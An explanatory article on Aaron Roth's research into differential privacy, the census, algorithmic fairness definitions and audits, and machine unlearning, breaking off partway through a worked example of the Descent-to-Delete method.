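# Aaron Roth on building privacy, fairness and data deletion into algorithms

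## The argument for formal constraints, with differential privacy as the model case

Aaron Roth is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he is the Henry Salvatori Professor of Computer and Cognitive Science. He works on machine learning, privacy, fairness and game theory. Nearly all of his work is joint, much of it with his Pennsylvania colleague Michael Kearns. His two books are *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), a textbook written with Cynthia Dwork of Harvard, and *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), written with Kearns for general readers.

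Both books rest on the idea that people who want an algorithm to respect a social value should define that value mathematically. The definition then becomes a formal constraint, a condition the algorithm must satisfy while it pursues its main goal.

### The argument of *The Ethical Algorithm*

*Ethical Algorithm Design*, Kearns and Roth's short 2020 summary of their book, starts from how machine learning works. A learning algorithm searches a huge family of possible models for the one that scores best on an objective, usually some measure of average error or profit. There is no reason to expect that model to have any other good property. Unless its designers also require privacy and fairness, it may memorize training records in a form that outsiders can recover, or perform much worse on a minority group.

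Arithmetic explains the second failure. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from one group and 100 from another. One model is wrong about 10% of the large group and 40% of the small one, for 130 mistakes. A second model is wrong about 15% of each, for 150 mistakes. Training that minimizes total mistakes will select the first model, because the small group makes up only a tenth of the applicants.

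The data add problems of their own. Developers often train on whatever is cheap to collect, such as arrests in place of crimes, or medical spending in place of illness. If police watch Black citizens more closely, arrests will overstate their share of crime, and a model that predicts arrests well will reproduce the error. (A formal constraint does not automatically fix this. If designers check the constraint against the same arrest records, the bias passes straight through.)

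None of this requires bad intent. In a book excerpt that the university published as *To Improve Algorithms, Embed Human Principles Into Code* (Lerner, 2019), Kearns and Roth blame the standard design principles of machine learning, which highly trained engineers apply with care. In the 2020 summary, they write that the vast majority of documented cases of algorithmic bias seem to be accidents of this sort. They give no count, so this is best read as an informed impression. Their argument doesn't depend on it, though, because if careful and decent engineers can produce a discriminatory model by following standard practice, hiring decent engineers cannot be the whole remedy.

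Kearns and Roth propose making fairness an explicit constraint. The designer chooses the model h that minimizes error(h) subject to unfairness(h) ≤ γ, where γ is a number that somebody has to pick. This requires more precision than law or ordinary speech. A statute can use the word "fair" and leave the hard cases to a court, but an optimization procedure needs a formula. Kearns and Roth accept that a formula will capture only part of what fairness means, but they claim that part is still worth having.

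In Scientific American's *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help* (2019), Kearns and Roth also point out that adding a fairness condition to a lending model will generally raise its overall error, since the condition only makes the problem harder. Solving the problem again for each value of γ gives a trade-off curve, the set of best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy. Mathematics can be used to compute the curve and rule out models that are worse on both counts, but not to choose a point on it. Kearns and Roth are less settled on who should choose than the rest of the argument suggests. The magazine article gives the decision to "executives, companies and scientists", while the 2020 summary calls it a policy decision with no universal answer.

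### What differential privacy guarantees

This program has gone furthest on privacy, where a simpler approach had already failed. For a long time, the standard way to protect people in a dataset was to delete their names. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency released state employees' hospital records without names, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that patients were safe. As a reviewer for the Cato Institute retells the story from *The Ethical Algorithm*, a graduate student named Latanya Sweeney found six records that matched Weld's birthday. Only one belonged to someone in his zip code, and she sent it to his office. Sweeney later estimated that birth date, sex and zip code together single out 87% of Americans, according to University of Washington course material.

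Publishing only totals does not solve the problem either. Dwork and Roth describe an attack that needs just two harmless-looking questions: how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named Mr. X have it? Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

These failures share a cause. Whether a release is safe depends on what else an attacker knows, and the publisher can't know that. Differential privacy avoids the difficulty by constraining the computation itself. Take a randomized algorithm M and any two datasets x and y that differ by one person's record. In the form that Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, gives in a set of lecture slides, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

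Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Two random outputs are called (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if they satisfy this inequality in both directions. So the definition requires the outputs with and without any one person's data to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, whatever the other records contain.

The parameter ε limits how much anyone can learn about one person's record from the output. With δ = 0, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^ε. Someone who starts with even odds that Alice's record is in the data can end up at most 73% sure that it is when ε = 1, but more than 99% sure when ε = 5. Calling an algorithm "differentially private" therefore means little without stating ε. *Randomized Response Surveys*, a guide from the open-source privacy project OpenDP, notes that theorists often recommend an ε of about 1.

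The parameter δ allows for failure. The privacy researcher Desfontaines gives the example of an algorithm that returns 42 with probability 1 − δ and the entire database with probability δ. This algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so people who use a nonzero δ make it extremely small.

Privacy losses also add up, so that two analyses of the same data with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of at most 1. A data holder can therefore track the total against a budget. Dwork and Roth connect this to what they call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Under this law, overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, whatever method is used to protect the data.

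### A worked example: randomized response

The oldest method that satisfies the definition is a survey technique from 1965. A researcher wants to know what share of people have done something embarrassing. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone whose true answer is no will say "yes" with probability 1/4, so anyone who said "yes" can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin flips. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, and the same holds for "no" answers, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0.

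The researcher can still estimate the overall share. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is q = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2, so p = 2q − 1/2. If 40% of people say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.40 − 0.5 = 30%.

Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had answered honestly. The researcher would need roughly 4,600 respondents to bring the error down to 1.4.

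Course notes from the University of Pennsylvania derive the whole trade-off curve by varying the bias of the first coin. Here is the curve for a true share of 30% and 1,000 respondents.

| Chance that the first coin calls for the truth | Chance that a given answer is true | ε | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 15.8 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 3.1 |
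| 90% | 95% | 2.94 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 100% | no limit | 1.4 |

Respondents in this survey don't have to trust anybody. If they instead give their true answers to a trusted organization, which adds noise only to the published total, the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy improves a great deal. The standard method adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, however large the population is. That is 0.13 percentage points among 1,000 people, but 13 percentage points on a city block with ten residents. Much of the argument about the census is about this difference between large and small populations.

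### Which secrets it protects

Dwork and Roth illustrate the limits of differential privacy with a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. The study has hurt him, and the insurer now knows more about his health than before. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so Dwork and Roth hold that it leaked nothing about him. Differential privacy covers what an observer could learn only from a person's own data, not what the observer could infer by combining a general fact about the population with something they already knew.

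This limit is defensible, because any definition that blocked the second kind of inference would also block medical research. But it leaves the smoker unprotected from that inference, and this gap in protection grows as models get better at inferring private traits from ordinary behavior.

### The census

The largest public test of differential privacy has been the US census. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a respondent, yet the Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. In principle, an attacker can treat these statistics as equations and solve for individual residents' data. For example, if a block has two residents with an average age of 40 and the older one is 50, the other must be 30.

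The Bureau tried such an attack on its own 2010 data. According to the Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the tests showed that an attacker could re-identify more than 52 million people by linking census records to commercial datasets. The Bureau had until then relied on "swapping", exchanging the records of similar nearby households. For 2020 it moved to differential privacy. Kearns and Roth had written in 2019 that this would apply to every statistic from the 2020 census, but the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that allocate seats in Congress. It did add noise to the detailed data that states use to draw districts. Critics said the distortion made the figures unusable, and Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop it, but the Bureau went ahead.

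Some critics also doubted the threat. The Bureau's reconstruction had matched 46% of the real records, but they argued that an attacker might do about as well by guessing from public knowledge of who lives where. Roth and six coauthors addressed this point in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022). They built an attack that searches for a dataset whose statistics match the published ones. The search is partly random, so they ran it many times and ranked each reconstructed record by how often it came up. Records that came up more often were more likely to be real, so an attacker would know which guesses to trust.

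The researchers compared the attack, which needed only an ordinary desktop computer, with baselines that guessed from the true distribution of people in the nation, state, county, tract or block. Starting from random data, the attack beat every baseline except the block-level one. When it started from a baseline, it beat that baseline too, even at block level.

This is good evidence that exact statistics give away individual records, beyond what the general makeup of a neighborhood would suggest. But the census experiments used synthetic records that the Bureau had released for testing, and the reconstructed records have no names. Dick and colleagues cite earlier work for the step of linking records to names. Researchers at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain challenged that step in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023). They reported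 experiments in which the ranking could not guide an attacker to anyone's identity or attributes, and concluded that the threat did not justify the loss of accuracy. Both groups could be right, because they are partly measuring different things. The statistics could give away records even if this ranking is a poor tool for finding a named person, and the Bureau has to plan for attackers with better tools.

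### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Kearns and Roth described differential privacy as increasingly widely used in industry and government. Apple uses it to learn which emoji people type, and LinkedIn uses it to publish labor market statistics. A newer application is training language models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch under differential privacy. The usual training method caps how far any single example can move the model at each step, then adds noise to the combined update. Google reported ε ≤ 2 with a tiny δ, and said the model was about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) rather than each person, so someone whose details recur across many passages gets much weaker protection.

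On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to stop using noise. Desfontaines reproduces the order in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. Agencies must prefer "coarsening", such as rounding or reporting in ranges, and may suppress data as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, so the Census Bureau cannot go back to the method it used in 2010.

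The order's stated aim was accuracy. According to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding, and even critics of the 2020 system have expressed deep concern about the order. By August the Bureau had indefinitely delayed the one-year figures from the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey. In June, Wang (2026) had reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that data for redistricting might shrink too. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* describes an August conference at which officials conceded that the Bureau would have to stop publishing some data. One official there granted the critics' best point, that small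 groups have historically suffered most from privacy methods. The matter was still open in October, when Hardy (2026) mentioned changes to privacy protection among the proposals for the 2030 census in *Counted*.

Rounding offers some protection because it makes the statistics less precise, which Dick and colleagues say is the only defense against their attack. But it doesn't guarantee privacy. In the example of Mr. X, rounding both answers to the nearest ten will usually make them agree. But if the true counts are 25 and 24, the published ones are 30 and 20, which reveals his secret. Under the new rules the Bureau still trades privacy against accuracy, but it no longer has an ε to state how much of one it gave up for the other.

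### Two objections

One objection is that a definition is always narrower than the value it stands for. Differential privacy does not address whether a company should have collected people's locations in the first place, whether they agreed to it, or whether an insurer may act on what it infers. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues called the general mistake of overlooking this gap the "formalism trap". People argue over what fairness means in each setting, and no formula can settle the argument. The Cato Institute's reviewer made the related complaint that *The Ethical Algorithm* talks early on of quantitative definitions that many people could agree on, but ends abruptly with a "case-by-case" approach.

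Kearns and Roth concede that no single formal definition could cover everything people mean by privacy. But they argue that working out a definition exposes bad ideas that sound sensible, such as deleting names or hiding race from a lending model. The model can usually infer race from other data, and hiding it can widen the gap in error rates by forcing one model to fit different populations. Their argument is convincing for privacy, because differential privacy replaced methods that plainly failed. But privacy may be the easy case. Researchers converged on one definition of it, whereas several definitions of fairness contradict each other, and Kearns and Roth admit that explainability still lacks a good definition.

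The other objection is that studying an algorithm on its own misses the social system around it. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a risk score that satisfies a fairness condition and then goes to a judge. The judge may follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others, so the sentences may not satisfy the condition even though the scores do. Here too Kearns and Roth largely agree. They call their own field's focus on isolated problems myopic and look to game theory to model how people respond to an algorithm and how those responses change the data it later learns from.

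That helps when people have goals that a modeler can write down, such as applicants deciding whether to invest in a qualification. The census was different because many people who relied on the data never accepted the Bureau's choice of constraint or its choice of a point on the trade-off curve. A better model of their incentives might have predicted the complaints, but it would not have given the Bureau the authority to settle them.

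## Fairness: conflicting definitions, hidden subgroups and audits

The best-known dispute over algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reporters found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

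### Why the definitions conflict

ProPublica compared error rates. A tool's false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it misses. Northpointe's defense was closer to calibration, which requires scores to match actual reoffending rates within each group. For example, about 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% should reoffend. For a tool that only answers yes or no, the nearest equivalent is that a "yes" should be correct equally often in each group.

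Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a tool will usually fail one test or the other. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who reoffend, and let PPV be the share of positive predictions that are correct. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is the arithmetic for two groups of 1,000 people, with 80% of positive predictions correct and a 20% false negative rate in both.

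| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A designer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by flagging another 120 people who will not reoffend. But then only half of the group's positive predictions would be correct, and nobody in group A would be better off.

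In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would give a false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because the tool had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even approximate versions can hold together only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The result also covers scores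 that people assign, so replacing the software with a judge would not avoid it.

Kearns and Roth accept that there is no universal definition of fairness. They discussed how to proceed without one at a Brookings event in January 2020, transcribed in *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020). Roth advised asking which mistakes do harm in a given setting, then requiring that they not fall disproportionately on one group. In lending, the harmful mistake might be rejecting someone who would have repaid.

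This works well when people agree on the harm, but in the COMPAS case they don't. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about false positives, a future victim cares about false negatives, and a judge needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone.

### Why hiding race or sex can fail

In consumer lending, US law takes what may seem the simpler approach of keeping race and sex out of the model, as Kearns noted at the event.

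Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't keep the information from the model, and it can add to the model's mistakes. Suppose 900 applicants to a college could afford coaching that adds 100 points to a test score, and 100 could not. Coached applicants will succeed if they score above 1200, and uncoached ones if they score above 1100. A fifth of each group scores between 1100 and 1200. A model that cannot see who had coaching must use one cutoff for everyone. A cutoff of 1100 wrongly admits 180 coached applicants, and a cutoff of 1200 wrongly rejects 20 uncoached ones, so training to minimize mistakes will lead to 1200. A model that could see the group would use both cutoffs and make no mistakes.

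Kearns and Roth therefore want designers to constrain a model's outputs instead of its inputs. That means somebody has to hold data on race and sex, if only to measure the error rates.

### Subgroups that broad categories miss

A constraint on outputs still has to specify which groups it covers. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), by Kearns, Neel, Roth and Steven Wu, describes how a model can pass every test on broad groups and still treat narrower ones as badly as possible. Suppose a population is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. A rule that accepts all Black men and white women but rejects all Black women and white men would accept half of each race and half of each sex.

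| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A decision rule can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, yet treat subgroups defined by both race and sex unequally. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. A training procedure that equalizes only the four broad groups can still produce such a rule.

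Their remedy is subgroup fairness, which applies the condition to a very large collection G of overlapping groups. For false positives, a model D must satisfy, for every group g in G,

Pr[x ∈ g, y = 0] × |FP(D) − FP(D, g)| ≤ γ.

Here y = 0 marks the people for whom a positive prediction would be wrong, FP(D) is the overall false positive rate, and FP(D, g) is the rate within the group. The condition multiplies a group's disparity by its size. The version for acceptance rates uses the group's share of the whole population. In the table, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below average, which gives an unfairness of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For women as a whole, the unfairness is zero.

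The weighting is there because nobody can reliably estimate error rates for a tiny group. But it also allows larger gaps for small minorities. With γ = 0.005, a group that makes up a tenth of the relevant population can face a gap of up to 5 percentage points, while one that makes up a hundredth can face a gap of up to 50.

The collection also can't include every possible group. Any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, so requiring fairness to every set would rule out every model that makes mistakes. Kearns and colleagues limit G to groups that can be described simply using protected attributes, such as combinations of race, sex and age. Even so, 18 yes-or-no attributes give 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. The data needed grows roughly with the number of attributes, which is manageable, but searching all those groups is harder.

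### Auditing as a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, an algorithm receives labeled examples and a class of simple rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels clearly better than guessing, the algorithm must find a rule that also beats guessing, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

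If a model treats a subgroup differently, membership in the subgroup helps predict the model's decisions. In the example above, knowing that an applicant is a Black woman is enough to predict that the rule will reject her. An auditor can therefore use the model's decisions as labels and try to predict them from protected attributes alone. If a simple rule predicts them well, it points to a subgroup that the model treats differently.

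Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, so under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee that it will find every violation. In practice, engineers often solve hard learning problems with ordinary tools such as regression, and auditors can use the same tools because auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. A large gap found this way is evidence of unfairness, but the search may miss gaps that exist.

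Training a fair model then becomes a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. In each round:

1. The learner picks the model that minimizes error plus penalties for the subgroups found so far.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup that fares worst under the average of all the learner's models, and adds a penalty for it.

At the game's equilibrium, the learner has the most accurate mixture of models that satisfies the constraint. Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game gets close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, provided both sides can solve their learning problems perfectly. For their experiments, they used a simpler version that is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

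### What the experiments found

The first test used records on 1,994 US communities. The model predicted whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime, and the 18 protected attributes mostly described the racial makeup of residents and police. Along the trade-off curve, error rose from 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% with none. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong 30% of the time, so complete subgroup fairness halved the model's advantage over that simple rule.

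Partial fairness added much less error. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the method on the same crime data and on three other datasets, covering law students, school pupils and adult incomes. On the crime data, they cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005, while error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, that is like shrinking a gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

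They also tested whether fairness on single attributes would be enough. It left substantial subgroup unfairness on three of the four datasets, but on the law school data it came close to producing subgroup fairness on its own. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes subgroup violations as pervasive in practice. These experiments alone can't support a claim that strong, since the largest of the four datasets had 2,053 records.

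Because the auditor might have missed an unfair subgroup, the researchers checked its work on the crime data by exhaustively searching 400 subgroups defined by two racial attributes. At the start, 61% of these had an unfairness above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds, all were below 0.0028.

On the income data, however, the algorithm had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured every result on the data they had trained on, so the experiments don't establish how well the gains carry over to new people. Each record in the crime data describes a town rather than a person, which makes it an odd test of fairness to individuals.

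### What an individual is promised

Kearns and colleagues admit that standard group definitions of fairness, even when perfectly satisfied, guarantee "essentially nothing" about how any one person will fare. If a lender wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in every group, an applicant who is wrongly rejected learns only that the same mistake is equally common in other groups.

Some definitions do protect individuals. One requires a model to treat similar people similarly, which depends on an agreed measure of similarity. Another, which Roth helped develop in 2016, forbids favoring a less qualified person over a more qualified one, but it needs strong assumptions about how qualifications relate to the data. Subgroup fairness is a compromise that covers much narrower groups without those assumptions, though it still guarantees only averages within each group.

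### Multicalibration and its cost in data

Calibration can hide errors for subgroups in the same way. A lender's 20% risk scores might be accurate for women and for Black applicants but far too high for Black women. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues addressed this with multicalibration, which they developed independently of the work on gerrymandering. It requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group in a large collection, so about 20% of the people in any such group who get a score of 20% should default.

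Unlike equal error rates, multicalibration doesn't force a sacrifice in accuracy, because a forecaster who knew everyone's true probability of default would satisfy it for every group at once. But choosing it means siding with Northpointe in the COMPAS dispute. When base rates differ, a multicalibrated score will violate at least one of the other two conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, unless it predicts perfectly.

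Much of Roth's recent work is about how much data multicalibration needs. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Natalie Collina, Jiuyao Lu, Georgy Noarov and Roth proved that the amount grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, rather than four times. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the amount grows only as 1/ε². But the method that achieves this splits the population into up to 2^k cells for k groups, so it is practical only when k is small.

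In *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), the same four authors studied predictions made one after another, with no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They proved that total error over T predictions must grow roughly as T^(2/3) in the worst case. A 2025 algorithm by Noarov, Roth and two others already achieves that rate, so no future algorithm can do substantially better. Ordinary calibration is strictly easier, although the proven difference could be very small.

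The algorithms that needed the least data chose scores partly at random. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, illustrate the drawback with two equally common types of people. In terms of loans, suppose one type never defaults and the other always does. A predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. Of the people who score 1/3, exactly a third default, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Yet two identical people can get different scores, and both scores are far from their true risk.

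Noarov and Roth removed the randomness without making the amount of data needed grow faster as the error shrinks. Previously, the best rate for a predictor with fixed scores was about 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving the error took 64 times as much data. As a type of person appears more often in the data, their method narrows the range of scores that type can get, then fixes one score in advance.

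These results describe the hardest cases and leave out constant factors, so a lender can't use them to calculate how many records it needs. They do show that checking many groups requires more records, and that treating identical people the same way adds little to the number required.

Okoroafor (2026) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that, for some collections of groups, learning a multicalibrated predictor takes less computation than measuring the error of a given predictor. It could therefore be easier for a company to comply with a multicalibration requirement than for a regulator to verify compliance.

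One response is to recruit more people to search. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), Ira Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth adapted the bug bounties that software companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. A participant submits a group and a model that does better on it than the main model. If the improvement holds up on test data, the organizer builds the submitted model into the main one. The method finds only groups that participants think to look for, but nobody has to list them in advance.

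### What Kearns and Roth asked of regulators

Kearns and Roth took their case for audits to policymakers in a Brookings brief, *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, and at the January 2020 event. They argued that US technology regulation was reactive. The Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations that journalists had uncovered. Academics and reporters also ran most algorithm audits, one at a time and often in breach of the companies' terms of service.

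They wanted regulators to run automated audits continuously, with black-box access that would let them submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the code. They told companies worried about trade secrets that only regulators would have access, and only for regulatory purposes. Financial regulators already see trading data detailed enough to reveal a hedge fund's strategy. They conceded that agencies would need many more people trained in computer science.

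Kearns and Roth also conceded that an audit may not reveal who is at fault. One study found that Google showed ads for science and technology jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers were willing to pay more for women's clicks. They still thought such gaps were worth measuring, as a first step toward understanding them.

Roth's strongest argument came from a conversation with New York officials who were looking into claims of gender bias in Apple's credit card. They told him that many lenders have the data to check for bias but choose not to, because the results could come out in a lawsuit. Vague rules therefore give lenders a reason not to check. Roth wanted regulation to specify what lenders must measure and achieve, and Kearns wanted the law to force companies to check for bias.

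The brief makes auditing sound easier than it is, though. Kearns and Roth say that comparing false positive rates takes only black-box experiments and a few averages, but it also requires data on outcomes. Lenders learn whether people repay only if they lend to them, so neither lenders nor regulators can directly count the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that required employers using hiring software to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and to publish a summary. That comparison would reveal a rule that accepts only Black men and white women. But the audits were yearly, employers or their suppliers paid for them, and the law set no maximum gap between groups. The audits also compared selection rates instead of errors. This avoids having to know how rejected applicants would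 have performed, but it can't show whether the software rejects qualified people.

### The injustice behind the statistics

Nicol Turner Lee, the sociologist who moderated at Brookings, objected that Kearns and Roth were adding ethics to something already flawed. A small gain in a model's accuracy does not correct the biased policing behind arrest data.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime, but police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a quarter of those in the second. A model that predicts a 10% risk in the first neighborhood and 5% in the second is perfectly calibrated to the arrest records, so it passes the fairness test while repeating the bias of the police. Policing could also account for part of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 39% that brings the definitions of fairness into conflict. Chouldechova herself warns that fairness is a social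 and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

Roth replied that better data can often improve both fairness and accuracy, and that researchers like him may talk about trade-offs too much. His example was a product meant to direct help to the sickest patients, which used medical spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had lower costs than other equally sick patients because they had less access to care, so the product underestimated their needs. Predicting health directly would have served everyone better. Kearns added that the company would have to pay to collect the health data.

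Kearns also described a problem that better data would not fix. A neighborhood may be a poor credit risk today because banks refused to lend there for years, and lending there for a while could benefit both the banks and the neighborhood. He said a model could in principle account for this, but researchers had done very little work on it. He also said "there's no algorithm to fix" biased policing and sentencing.

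So Kearns and Roth grant most of the objection. Their remaining case is that measurement can expose an injustice if the auditor has a measure that the injustice hasn't distorted. In the medical case, researchers could compare costs with records of actual illness, but for arrests there is often no second record to compare.

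## Machine unlearning: removing a person's data from a trained model

Designers can impose a privacy or fairness constraint before they train a model, but a deletion request arrives after the model has learned from the person's data. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and California followed in 2020. Similar rights took effect in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Utah in 2023, according to *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023).

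A company can easily delete a person's row from a database, but if it has already used the row to train a model, the person's influence remains in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Attackers can sometimes extract training records from a model. The company could remove the influence by retraining without the record, but retraining a large model is expensive and deletion requests keep coming.

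It is less clear whether the law requires retraining. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes 2020 draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which warned that erasure might be impossible without retraining the model or "deleting the model altogether". The paper adds that regulators were still working out when a trained model itself contains personal data.

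### What counts as unlearning

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it is (almost) as if a company had never used the deleted data. Roth's work on it began with *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020), which adapted a definition that Antonio Ginart and colleagues proposed in 2019. The definition borrows its measure of closeness from differential privacy. Let U be the model a company publishes after a deletion, and R the model it would have published after retraining on the remaining data. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if U and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable after every deletion request. When ε and δ are small, nobody who sees the published model can reliably tell whether the company retrained.

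Differential privacy compares one algorithm's output on two datasets, while unlearning compares two ways of producing a model for the same dataset, the one left after the deletion. Unlearning therefore allows a model to depend heavily on Alice's record until she asks for its removal. If an attacker extracts the record in March and Alice deletes it in April, the attacker still has it, even if the unlearning is perfect.

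Cohen and colleagues also find the definition too narrow, because it doesn't apply to services such as public bulletin boards. If Bob has copied Alice's post, the board's later contents will depend on her data even after the operator deletes the original. They propose that after a deletion, a company's behavior should depend on the person's data only insofar as the data had already affected other people. By this standard, a company that trains a model with differential privacy and then discards the data can ignore deletion requests, since no one person had much effect on the model. That may not satisfy everyone who asks for deletion. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that limiting the influence of training data is not the same as carrying out a later request to remove particular information.

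### How Descent-to-Delete works

The method builds on gradient descent, the standard way to train a model. Each step of gradient descent nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces average error fastest. Neel and colleagues assume that the error is convex, meaning roughly that its surface is shaped like a bowl. The company then proceeds as follows:

1. It trains the model until the parameters are very close to the bottom of the bowl, and saves them privately.
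2. When someone requests deletion, it removes the record and starts from the saved parameters instead of from scratch.
3. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the remaining data, and saves the result for the next request.
4. It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to a copy of the parameters and publishes the copy.

This works because deleting one record barely moves the optimum, the point where the model's error is lowest. Suppose the error's curvature is always between m and M, with m above zero, and any one person's error changes with a slope of at most L. Then deleting one of n records moves the optimum by at most 2L/(mn). Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance by at most (M − m)/(M + m), which is less than 1, so a few steps close most of the gap and the noise hides the rest.

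### A worked example

Suppose the model is the mean of about 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and new people join as others leave. Computing a mean doesn't require gradient descent, but using it here makes the arithmetic easy to follow. One deletion moves the mean by at most 1/99, or about 0.0101. With a suitable step size, each gradient step halves the distance to the new mean, so five steps divide that distance by 32.

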